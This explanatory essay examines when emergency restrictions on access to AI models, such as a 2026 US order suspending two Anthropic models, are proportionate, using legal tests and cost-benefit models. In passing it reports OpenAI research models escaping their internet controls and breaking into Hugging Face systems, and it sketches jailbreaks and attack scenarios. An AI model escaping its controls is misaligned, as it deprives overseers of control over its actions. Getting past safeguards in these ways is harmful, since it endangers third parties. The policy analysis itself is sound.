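# Proportionality of temporary restrictions on access to AI systems during emergencies

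## What it means to restrict access to AI in an emergency

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

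An access restriction limits who may use an AI system, for what or how much, without necessarily stopping its development. An emergency is a serious threat, present or imminent, that ordinary rules and procedures cannot deal with in time. The choice of whether to restrict access can arise with any powerful AI system that many people rely on and that might cause serious harm, either through misuse by a few people or by its own actions. The questions are when an emergency justifies a restriction, how many people the restriction may affect, how long it may last and who should bear the burden.

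### How people reach a model

How much a restriction can achieve depends on where the model runs. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, numbers set during training that determine how it answers a request. The weights of most leading models are stored on servers that the developer controls. People chat with these models through an app or a website. Companies that build them into their own products use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Other customers buy access from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In each case, requests go to a server, and whoever runs the server can refuse them.

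Each route to a model can be closed and reopened separately. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it reopened its own app, coding tool and developer platform on July 1, with the three big cloud platforms to follow as soon as possible. When a company loses API access, its own customers are cut off too. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers could rein in a model after release, notes that these indirect users are harder to identify than paying customers.

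Access is harder to restrict once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and run the model on a private machine with no connection to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as examples of such open-weight models, and treats their release as irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) explain that the developer can no longer monitor how people use a downloaded copy, limit how fast they use it, revoke their access, repair the safeguards or withdraw the product. They also cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

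Once a model's weights are public, only weak measures remain. Websites that host the model can take it down, which puts off casual users, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also look for indirect signs of trouble. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for patterns of abuse on similar hosted systems and checking modified versions that people post in public. Neither measure disables the copies people already have. Better engineering will not remove this limit, because it has the same source as the qualities people want from open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run a model locally alongside the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use.

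An order to restrict access works mainly on hosted models and does little about those whose weights have been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that is right, restricting a hosted model can withhold roughly the capabilities that open models have yet to reach, plus whatever the hosted model's safeguards would have let through in the meantime. Theft of a closed model's weights could erase that lead, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

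### The range of measures

A developer has many options between leaving a hosted model alone and switching it off. The table lists six, from mildest to most severe, each with an invented example of a use it would stop.

| Measure | What changes | A use it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safety classifiers | A smaller AI system that screens requests and answers blocks more of them | A request to turn a known software flaw into working attack code |
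| Usage caps | Users get fewer requests per hour or day | A set of automated accounts that writes propaganda round the clock |
| Withdrawal of one function | The developer turns off a single ability, such as web browsing | An AI agent that probes other organisations' websites for weak points |
| Vetted access | Only users whose identity or purpose someone has checked may continue | An anonymous request for help in altering a pathogen |
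| Exclusion by country or nationality | People in, or from, a named country lose the model | A software firm in that country using the model to write code, whatever the code is for |
| Suspension for all users | Nobody outside the developer can use the model | Everything, down to a clinic's note-taking software |

Even the mildest of these restrictions has drawbacks. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique that had worried the government in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which inconveniences many people who never posed any risk.

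Usage caps suit harms that depend on volume. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, making automated agents practical for users. Journalists then discover that a political opposition is using such agents to destabilise a small country. A second network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the cap after several months of tracking down the culprits and adding controls. The restriction works in this case because the harm requires thousands of prompts, far more than most honest users need.

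Their other case goes the opposite way. Someone leaks the weights of a strong rival model, and people use it to write attacks that get past the filters on a hosted model, which then gives out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The hosted model's developer considers keeping the service open to approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could use the leaked model to hack into the approved accounts and continue. It removes all access, strengthens its defences using a copy of the leaked model, tests them and only then restores the service. Both stories are hypothetical, and neither shows how often events would take either course. They do show that limiting access to approved users protects people only to the extent that those users' accounts are secure.

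The table's ranking is also only approximate. A bar on foreign nationals is narrower on paper than a suspension for everyone, but in June it became a general suspension within hours because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Vetted access returned before general access, when the government approved a set of US organisations for Mythos 5 on June 26, four days before it lifted the order on Fable 5. Without identity checks, lists of approved users or adjustable caps already in place, an authority in a hurry has few options besides the bottom row of the table. Severity also depends on the user. A cap that a student never notices can stop a company whose product sends the model thousands of requests an hour, and a person in an excluded country loses all access.

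The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a bill proposed by US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of covered systems to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, cut off all user access, and stop inference, the process by which a model produces its answers. Lieu's office describes the government's response as graduated, from a slowdown to a full shutdown depending on how serious the incident is.

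### Restrictions, pauses and bans

People use the phrase "kill switch" for measures with different effects. A pause in development stops a developer from training or running a model internally, and customers may notice nothing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a system of this sort, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in November 2026. Each research job that uses a model registers with a central service called Control Room and gets an identification number. Before the model answers, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the model stops answering it within 35 seconds, even though the researcher's code keeps running and sending requests. OpenAI has installed this system across its research infrastructure.

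An access restriction limits who can use a model outside the company that built it. The June order took Fable 5 away from the public and Mythos 5 away from the small number of trusted partners who had it, and left Anthropic's other models in service. But an access restriction can also affect work inside the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals on its own staff. Keeping some of a model's builders away from it could slow development.

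A ban, unlike a temporary restriction, has no planned end. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright, and some governments keep DeepSeek's tools off official devices. The Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment* gives both examples, and adds that Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services entirely. The case for these rules does not rest on an emergency. The tiers that Toh and Jain propose are also meant to be permanent, with the most capable class of system always open only to vetted organisations. Vetted access can therefore be either a standing policy or an emergency step. It is temporary if it has a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless someone renews it, or an exit condition, a stated fact or event that ends it. Without either, a "temporary" measure is hard to tell from a ban. California officials chose an exit condition for the emergency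 powers they proposed in November 2026. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would have to withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed.

### Kinds of emergency

Mass misuse means that people use a model to hurt others on a large scale. The standard fear is that a model gives someone the knowledge to build a weapon of mass destruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) lists mass misuse and loss of control as two widely acknowledged routes to an AI catastrophe. It uses "catastrophe" only for events on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The Lieu and Moran bill sets a lower threshold. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, it would let the US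 Department of Homeland Security act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. How often an emergency power is used depends heavily on the threshold.

Loss of control means a system acts outside the limits its operators set. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that these were research models with reduced safeguards, and that by OpenAI's account its products kept working and customer data was safe. Cutting off ChatGPT's users would have done little about such an event, because the company has to stop the models internally. Restricting access helps more when a public product misbehaves, but it may not undo actions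 the system has already started. If an AI agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, shutting down the agent does not cancel the payment.

The June order responded to another type of emergency, a newly found failure of safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards are meant to block. In this type of emergency the harm may not have happened yet, so the failure has to be judged by what it would let people do. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that is probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous help. It placed the Amazon finding in the mildest group and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. Outsiders had only Anthropic's evidence to go on, and the company had an obvious interest in that verdict.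 By its own account, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Finally, the emergency may come from a change in the world rather than in the model. A government at war might bar users in the enemy's territory, or officials might ask developers to stop their models from producing pictures of candidates in the week before a vote. This seems the easiest kind of emergency to abuse, because a government facing an election also benefits from blocking a tool its critics use. The Global Network Initiative lists both national security and control of information among the reasons states block AI services.

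### Who is involved and what has to be weighed

The authority that imposes a restriction is usually a government, but a developer can act on its own, and O'Brien and colleagues assume in their scenarios that it will. Developers hold most of the technical evidence about their models, so their testimony is necessary, but it may be biased because they lose money and reputation when they withdraw a model. Many of the users who lose access have never dealt with the developer or the authority. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that British customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning because of a letter from a foreign government. The third parties whom a restriction protects may never have used AI, such as patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker could otherwise disable. A restriction can also both protect and hinder the same people, such as the hospital's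 security staff, who may be using the same model to find weak points in its computers before an attacker does.

Courts often judge emergency measures by a proportionality test, which asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, serves it, limits people no more than necessary and does more good than harm. For AI, the answers depend partly on containment, welfare loss and scope. Containment is the part of the threatened harm that the restriction prevents or delays, and it shrinks if an attacker can get the same help from another model. Welfare loss is what the people cut off lose in income, health, safety, learning or well-being, and it grows with their dependence on AI. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes a security executive who says smaller companies are more likely to rely on the same few leading models. Scope is how many people, functions and routes of access the measure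 affects.

Duration changes the other three. In earlier cases cited by O'Brien and colleagues, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much had come to depend on either. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days when the order arrived, though Anthropic said the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. As a restriction goes on, its burdens grow, while rival models may catch up with the restricted one and defenders may finish their repairs. A suspension that is proportionate in its first week can therefore be disproportionate by its fourth, even if the order has not changed.

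## Legal and ethical theory: tests for a justified restriction

The proportionality test has slightly different versions. *Proportionality during Times of Crisis* (Ondřejek and Horák, 2024) starts from the version that the German legal theorist Robert Alexy made standard, which has three steps: suitability, necessity and a final balance. Other scholars treat the check on the measure's aim as a separate first step, which makes four.

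### One suspension, four steps

Suppose a hosted AI model has 40 million users in one country. A university team shows the government a jailbreak. If a user uploads the source code of the software that runs a water plant, the model will write a program that stops the pumps. No other public model can do this, and as far as anyone knows, no attacker has tried it. The government orders the developer to suspend the model for every user for 30 days.

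The order has a legitimate aim if officials want to keep the water running, but not if they want to punish the developer or help its rival. Officials rarely admit to such motives, so a judge has to infer them from conduct, such as whether the government treats similar models alike. The June order shows how hard this can be. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to break with the company. Neither fact proves a bad motive, since an official can act for a good reason and also enjoy the result.

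A restriction is suitable if it can advance its aim, even if it cannot fully achieve it, although in ordinary times a marginal contribution is not enough. The suspension is suitable because an attacker who lacks the program can no longer get it from the only public model that would write it. It would probably fail the test if a free open-weight model could write the same program. Anthropic raised this kind of objection in June, when it said that other public models could find the same flaws. Küsters argues more broadly in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5* that jailbreaks are a poor reason for a global shutdown because every leading model is open to them to some extent. That argument is weaker than it seems, because a jailbreak does more damage on a more capable model. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is what the model adds beyond what people could already do with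 other tools.

The suspension fails the necessity test, even though it had a good aim and would have worked. Ondřejek and Horák adopt a definition under which a measure is unnecessary if some alternative would serve the aim at least as well and limit people's rights less, judging by the limitation's scope, effect, duration and likelihood of being felt. The jailbreak works only when a user uploads source code. The developer can switch off file uploads within an hour, which would block the attack as completely as a suspension and leave everyone else able to write letters, study or ask about a rash.

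Judges applied the same reasoning to pandemic rules. A German court rejected compulsory twice-weekly Covid tests for slaughterhouse workers, mainly because the authorities could have exempted people who had little contact with others or tested only in justified cases, such as after a holiday. A Bavarian court rejected a ban on all parties and barbecues in public places because the danger came from large crowds, but the ban applied to gatherings of any size.

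The necessity step is weaker than it looks, though, because a less restrictive alternative counts only if it works equally well. Suppose the jailbreak works through ordinary typed text, so there is no single function to switch off, and the developer offers a new classifier that would stop 95% of attempts. Strictly speaking, the classifier is not an equal alternative, so the suspension passes the necessity step. A government can nearly always claim that the harsher measure is slightly more effective, and in such cases the outcome depends on the final balancing step.

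Alexy proposed a formula for weighing competing interests. For each interest, a judge multiplies how strongly the decision affects it (I), how important it is in the abstract (W), and how reliable the evidence is (R).

Case for restriction = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Subscript 1 refers to the interest the restriction protects, and subscript 2 to the users' rights. A result above 1 supports the restriction. Alexy scores a light effect as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. He scores reliable evidence as 1, plausible evidence as ½, and evidence that is merely not clearly false as ¼.

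If the water supply and the users' freedoms matter equally in the abstract, W cancels out. In the first week, the suspension is the only obstacle to an attacker. The harm is serious (4), it is plausible that the suspension would prevent it (½), and a week without the model is a light burden (1) that nobody doubts (1). The result is 2, and the suspension passes. By the third week the classifier is ready, so the suspension prevents only a moderate amount of extra harm (2, still with evidence at ½), and the burden on users has become moderate (2). The result is ½, and the suspension fails. The scores are rough judgements and another judge might choose others, but they show which facts the result depends on.

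### What human-rights law adds in an emergency

The proportionality test barely covers procedure, such as who must decide or how publicly. Human-rights law fills some of this gap. Article 4 of the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, lets a state suspend some of its obligations (called derogation) during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The main guides to this power are the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which legal experts drafted, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency* (2001). Neither guide binds states in the way the treaty does. The United States has ratified the treaty but declared that its courts could not apply Article 4 directly, so there the guides serve mostly as a standard for criticism.

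Few AI emergencies would justify derogating from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify. A jailbreak that endangered one water company would not meet this test, though an ongoing attack on most of a country's water plants might. The Human Rights Committee adds that even in a natural catastrophe or major industrial accident, states can usually manage with the limits on movement and assembly that the treaty allows in normal times. A government that suspends an AI model would therefore normally have to rely on these ordinary limitation clauses. Proportionality applies whether or not a state derogates, which makes the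 choice less important.

Both routes also require a legal basis. Under the Siracusa Principles, a limit on rights needs a law that is already in force, clear and accessible to everyone, and states should set out their procedures for declaring an emergency in advance. The June order met these requirements poorly. The letter was confidential, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes its legal basis in export rules as novel and uncertain. Those rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and it is doubtful that someone who types a question and reads the answer receives any technology, since they never see the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible at least on its face, but he also thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

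Each measure taken under a derogation must be strictly necessary in its severity, duration and geographic reach. General Comment 29 requires a separate justification for each measure, even when the state of emergency is valid. A government that has properly declared an emergency over attacks on water plants would still have to explain why it suspended a model in regions whose plants use different software. The state must end the derogation as soon as it can end the emergency, and must notify other countries if it extends the measures.

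The Siracusa Principles also rule out emergency measures that rest merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". Much of the case for restricting AI concerns dangers that have not yet occurred, so the distinction between apprehension and imminent danger matters a lot. A sensible test would be whether the model has demonstrated the dangerous capability. If a government has seen a model write a working attack program, it has evidence of a present danger, even if nobody has used the program. The fear that the next version might be able to write one may be well founded, and it may justify tests or a delay in releasing that version, but it is a weak basis for using emergency powers to suspend the current one.

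Finally, someone other than the government must be able to review the decision. The Siracusa Principles call for prompt and periodic review by the legislature and for remedies for people who claim that a measure goes too far, and they do not treat the government's own judgement as conclusive. General Comment 29 lets a state adjust how its courts work during an emergency but requires remedies to remain effective. For an AI suspension, an effective remedy would have to include a hearing within days, because a ruling issued after access is restored does little for the people who lost it.

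### Does Article 19 protect access to a model?

These rules apply only if cutting people off from a model interferes with a right. The most likely one is the right under Article 19 of the Covenant to seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media and across borders. In General Comment 34, the Human Rights Committee applied Article 19 to websites, blogs and other internet-based systems for spreading information, and to services that support them, such as search engines. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies it to government action on AI. If Article 19 protects access to a model, any restriction would have to be based on a clear and public law, serve one of the purposes the article lists, such as national security or public health, and be necessary and proportionate.

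A person who asks a model which medicines are safe to combine is seeking information, much as she would with a search engine. If a restriction blocks either one, she loses an answer, and Article 19 protects receiving information as well as imparting it. The claim that someone's speech is at stake is perhaps weaker for a model, because it composes a new answer instead of leading her to something another person has published.

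Two other objections are stronger. First, many people use AI for tasks that have little to do with information. A company whose AI agent schedules deliveries loses money when the agent stops, but Article 19 seems the wrong basis for protecting it. Second, the article protects access to information but doesn't guarantee access to a particular product. After the June order, people could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Access to AI therefore probably falls under Article 19 when people use it to learn or to express themselves, and the interference is more serious when fewer substitutes remain. An order that shut down every AI model in a country would be much harder to defend than one that shut down only the newest.

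If Article 19 applies, it favours narrow measures. General Comment 34 requires a state to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression it restricts and the threat. A government could show this for requests to write attack code, but could hardly do so for the rest of a general-purpose model's output, which a full suspension would also block.

According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law exempts from control. But the order relied on export-control rules, so the sanctions exemption may not apply. Those rules have an exception for software that is already widely available. Like the sanctions exemption, it reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information.

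Article 19 binds states, so a developer that withdraws its own model does not breach it. Companies still have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A developer acting alone should therefore be able to explain why a narrower step would not have been enough, although a court is unlikely to demand that explanation under Article 19.

### What society owes the people it cuts off

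Public-health ethics deals with a similar problem, because a quarantine also protects others by confining people who have done nothing wrong. In 2002 the Canadian physician Ross Upshur proposed four principles for such measures: the harm principle, least restrictive means, transparency and reciprocity. The harm principle allows the state to restrict people to stop them from harming others, but not merely for their own good. On this view, a government could not use an emergency power to cut adults off from a chatbot merely because it thinks they have come to depend on it.

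The principle of least restrictive means resembles the necessity step, but it also holds that authorities should ask for cooperation before they compel it. They might warn the developer and set a deadline for repairing the model, and issue an order only if the developer refuses or there is no time. According to Sacks, the government followed this sequence in June, asking Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and issuing the order after it refused. If his account is right, the complaint that officials used the harshest tool first is much weaker.

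Transparency requires authorities to give their reasons to the people affected. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the June order for resting on private reports and on decisions that a few people made in private. A government can have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, since publishing it teaches people to use it. But it can still publish what kind of harm it fears, how severe it thinks the danger is, who checked the evidence and what would end the restriction. Users need these facts to plan around the measure, and critics need them to challenge it.

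Reciprocity means that a society which asks some people to carry a burden for everyone's benefit owes them help in carrying it. During a quarantine, this might mean food deliveries, sick pay and a guarantee that people keep their jobs. AI users' claim to help seems stronger, because a quarantined person may be infected, while almost everyone who loses access to a model in a suspension poses no danger. They are more like drivers stuck behind a police roadblock set up to catch one car.

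Reciprocity and the balance step both support exemptions. In the water-plant example, a week without the model counted as a light burden (1). For a clinic that uses the model to translate for its patients, the same week might be a serious burden (4), and the result would fall from 2 to ½. A single order can therefore be proportionate for most users and disproportionate for a few. The clinic's staff should keep access if they can be told apart from attackers and their accounts are secure against the kind of break-in O'Brien and colleagues describe.

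The argument for compensation applies to losses that an exemption could not prevent. It has little support in international law. The Siracusa Principles call on states to compensate people who suffered injustice during or because of a derogation, which would help victims of a wrongful order but not people harmed by a justified one. The principle of reciprocity would cover both groups, because a clinic's loss is the same whether or not the government was right.

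A government that had to compensate 40 million people might hesitate to restrict access in a real disaster, and working out millions of small losses could cost more than the payments. Help in kind avoids much of this. The developer could send requests to an older model, as Anthropic now does with the requests that its Fable 5 classifier blocks, and let customers retrieve their data. The state could pay cash only to businesses and services that can prove large losses. A government that acts on weak evidence, or a developer that ignored a known flaw, should pay a larger share, since it would otherwise have little reason to take more care next time.

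### Critics of the test

Some critics argue that the balance step is an illusion because the things being weighed have no common measure. In 1988, US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of weighing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy's formula may make the problem worse by presenting a judge's preference as arithmetic. The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis has a related worry that balancing reduces rights to ordinary interests, which the state may trade away whenever the total favors doing so.

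The best reply to Scalia is that officials have to choose even when they cannot measure the interests at stake. A government that leaves the model running has also decided that the risk to the water supply is worth taking. Coarse comparisons are often possible without a common unit. Most people would agree, for example, that an hour without a chatbot matters less than a day without water. Scalia's criticism has more force in close cases, where a judge should perhaps admit that the scores do not settle the matter. The criticism also leaves the necessity step mostly untouched, and Ondřejek and Horák point out that courts struck down some pandemic rules without reaching the balancing step. Defenders of the test reply to Tsakyrakis that a judge can give rights a greater abstract weight than ordinary interests. This only partly answers his objection, since a large enough benefit would still outweigh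 the rights.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a different objection in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that courts should defer to the executive in an emergency. They reason that officials have secret information and can act quickly, while judges have neither advantage and are unlikely to correct the mistakes officials make under pressure. The argument seems to fit AI well, because an attack could take only hours, the intelligence behind an order may be secret, and few judges can assess a jailbreak.

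But the premise about information is weaker for AI than for terrorism. Developers hold much of the best evidence about their models, and outside testers can repeat many of the experiments. A court can let an order take effect at once and review it a week later, in a closed hearing if necessary. Full deference would give up considerable protection against excessive restrictions. Ondřejek and Horák note that under the lenient "rational basis" standard in US law, a court asks little more than whether a measure is a reasonable way to reach a legitimate goal. They think China's harshest Covid lockdowns would probably have passed. A month-long suspension of every AI model in a country might pass too, since it would certainly reduce misuse. Posner and Vermeule's case for deference is strong on the first day of an emergency, but it weakens with each day on which someone could have checked the evidence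 and did not.

Ondřejek and Horák accept that the ordinary proportionality test is too strict for a crisis and propose changing how courts apply it. In normal times, doubt counts against the government, a principle they call *in dubio pro libertate* ("when in doubt, for freedom"). Because the harms of an emergency measure are usually certain while its benefits are not, a court that follows this principle will strike down most emergency measures. They argue that in a crisis, courts should let doubt count in the government's favour and strike down a measure only if it is manifestly unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate on the evidence available. Courts should become stricter as evidence accumulates. The lenient test applies only to measures meant to deal with the crisis, and the government has to show that a measure is one of them.

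The precautionary test gives a sensible result in the water-plant case. The suspension is justified on Monday, when nobody knows whether turning off uploads would be enough, but not by Friday, when the developer has shown that the jailbreak cannot work without uploads. A court applying the test to the June order would have given the government considerable discretion when the order began, and less by the time the Commerce Department finished the review reported in Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

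## Decision models: when to restrict, how widely, and when to stop

Alexy's formula scores the benefit and burden of a restriction as light, moderate or serious. Weather forecasters make a similar comparison using money and probabilities. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. When the shepherd boy cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in all. A wolf that nobody chases off would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in all. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. If his estimates are sound, the village gains by answering every call, even if nearly nine in ten are false alarms.

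In the fable, villagers who answer the call always save the sheep. An access restriction can fail, because an attacker may turn to another model, so the rule needs one more term. A government should restrict access on a given day if

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance that the harm happens that day if the model stays open, H is the size of the harm, and e is containment, the share of the risk that the restriction removes. C is the total welfare loss in a day.

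### Estimating the terms

C is probably the easiest term to estimate, because researchers can survey users or observe what they do when a service stops. H is harder, and an official who wants to express it in money has to put a price on deaths and injuries. Past attacks at least indicate the scale of the more ordinary harms.

The daily chance, p, is even harder to estimate because the events are rare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) breaks the expected harm from misuse into the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that a success causes. It then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI to get the marginal risk. A jailbreak demonstration is evidence only about the chance of success. In June, the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes, so outsiders could not tell how many people it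 expected to try the jailbreak or what it thought they would attack.

Estimating e means predicting what attackers will do after they lose access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives each way of releasing a model an exposure multiplier, with public API access set at 1. If vetted access had a multiplier of 0.84, moving from public to vetted access would remove 16% of the risk. Cutting off half the users may remove less than half the risk, because one remaining attacker may be enough to cause the harm. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) similarly suggests that if weapons of mass destruction were easy to use, halving the number of people willing to use them might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

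### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hosted model has 10 million users, and each would lose $3 a day without it, so C is $30 million a day. Officials think there is a 0.2% chance each day that someone will use the model for an attack that does $10 billion of damage. At that rate, an attack within a year is slightly more likely than not. The expected harm is $20 million a day.

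Suspending the model for everyone would remove only 20% of this risk, because most attackers would find another tool. The suspension would therefore save $4 million a day but cost $30 million a day. It would break even if H reached $75 billion or p reached 1.5% a day. Better containment alone would not be enough, because even a suspension that stopped every attack would save only $20 million a day.

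Now suppose the jailbreak depends on one function, and the developer can limit that function to users whose identity it has checked. This restriction costs users $0.3 million a day and removes 16% of the risk.

| Measure | Daily cost | Risk removed | Daily benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted measure | $0.3m | 16% | $3.2m | +$2.9m |
| Full suspension | $30m | 20% | $4m | −$26m |
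| Extra effect of suspending everyone | $29.7m | 4 points | $0.8m | −$28.9m |

The last row matters most when the threat is larger. If H were $100 billion, the full suspension would bring $40 million a day in benefits, and an official who compared it only with doing nothing would impose it. But the targeted measure would already bring $32 million a day, so suspending everyone would add $8 million in benefits and $29.7 million in costs. The full suspension beats the targeted measure only if H is above about $371 billion.

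The targeted measure is not an equal alternative in law, so the necessity test alone does not rule out the full suspension. The comparison adds a reason against it: in the model, once the targeted measure is available, the full suspension brings very little extra benefit for its cost. This result depends on the targeted measure staying effective. If attackers broke into approved accounts and the measure removed only 2% of the risk, the full suspension would be the better choice from about $83 billion.

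Officials should make the same comparison at every step up in severity, considering only measures the developer can carry out. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a full set: limiting request rates, suspending one customer, retiring one model version and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. It found that four vendors offered these only in part. The Amazon and OpenAI procedures it cites are for retiring a model or service with advance notice, so they are of little use to an official with hours to act.

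### When to lift a restriction

The terms change while a restriction is in force. Repairs to the model's safeguards reduce p. As attackers find substitutes, e falls. Suppose that in the worked example p halves every 20 days and e halves every 30 days. Their product then halves every 12 days, because 1/20 + 1/30 = 1/12. The targeted measure starts out worth $3.2 million a day, so after t days it is worth

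$3.2m × 2^(−t/12)

The government should lift the measure when another day of it is worth less than the $0.3 million it costs. This happens after 12 × log₂(3.2 ÷ 0.3), or about 41 days. By then the measure has produced a net gain of about $38 million.

A fixed expiry date will usually miss the best day to end a restriction. The net gain would be about $27 million if the targeted measure expired after 14 days and about $28 million if it ran for 90 days. Because the measure is cheap, neither mistake is serious.

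With a full suspension, ending late is worse than ending early by a much wider margin. Suppose the jailbreak works through ordinary typed text, so no targeted measure is available, and H is $200 billion. The suspension is worth $80 million on its first day, and the best time to lift it is after 17 days, for a net gain of about $356 million. A 14-day expiry date would capture $348 million of that, while a 90-day suspension would produce a net loss of $1.3 billion. Expensive restrictions should therefore be set to expire early, while cheap ones can safely run longer.

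The stopping rule also depends on someone measuring p and e honestly, but the officials who imposed the restriction have a reason to find that the danger persists, and the developer has a reason to find that it has passed. An expiry date ends the restriction even if nobody measures anything, and it makes the government argue for an extension. Without one, the restriction becomes a ban if p × H × e starts above C and nobody repairs the model, because the stopping rule never ends it. An early expiry date seems best, with renewal only if the government can show that p × H × e would still exceed C for another period.

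How fast p falls depends on the work done during the restriction. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a slowdown in AI development, where the danger is loss of control. In this scenario, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk of catastrophe. The figure comes from one forecasting group's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A single jailbreak is presumably faster to repair. In both cases, the extra time helps mainly if someone uses it, so a government that asks for an extension should have to report what the developer repaired during the first period.

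Honest users also look for substitutes, so if they find another model quickly, C falls along with e. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares publishing a model's weights with various forms of controlled access, assuming that skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute at some random time. In this model, controlled access gives attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes at a faster rate than defenders. With Commey's illustrative inputs, attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so after one year roughly 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have found a substitute. In such a case a restriction could increase the danger, which would make e negative.

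Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and controlled access came out best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them, so the percentages mostly reflect the choice of ranges and do not show that open access is better. Controlled access did best where casual misuse was severe, coming out ahead in 38.2% of cases in the top quarter of the severity range and 2.5% in the bottom quarter. Restrictions are most effective against people who lack the skill or money to find another route.

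Commey also calculates the chance that defenders will finish their protection before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, defenders with a one-year head start finish first only 11% of the time, and an unlimited head start doesn't improve their chances. Before extending a restriction to let defenders catch up, a government should check that they are faster than the attackers.

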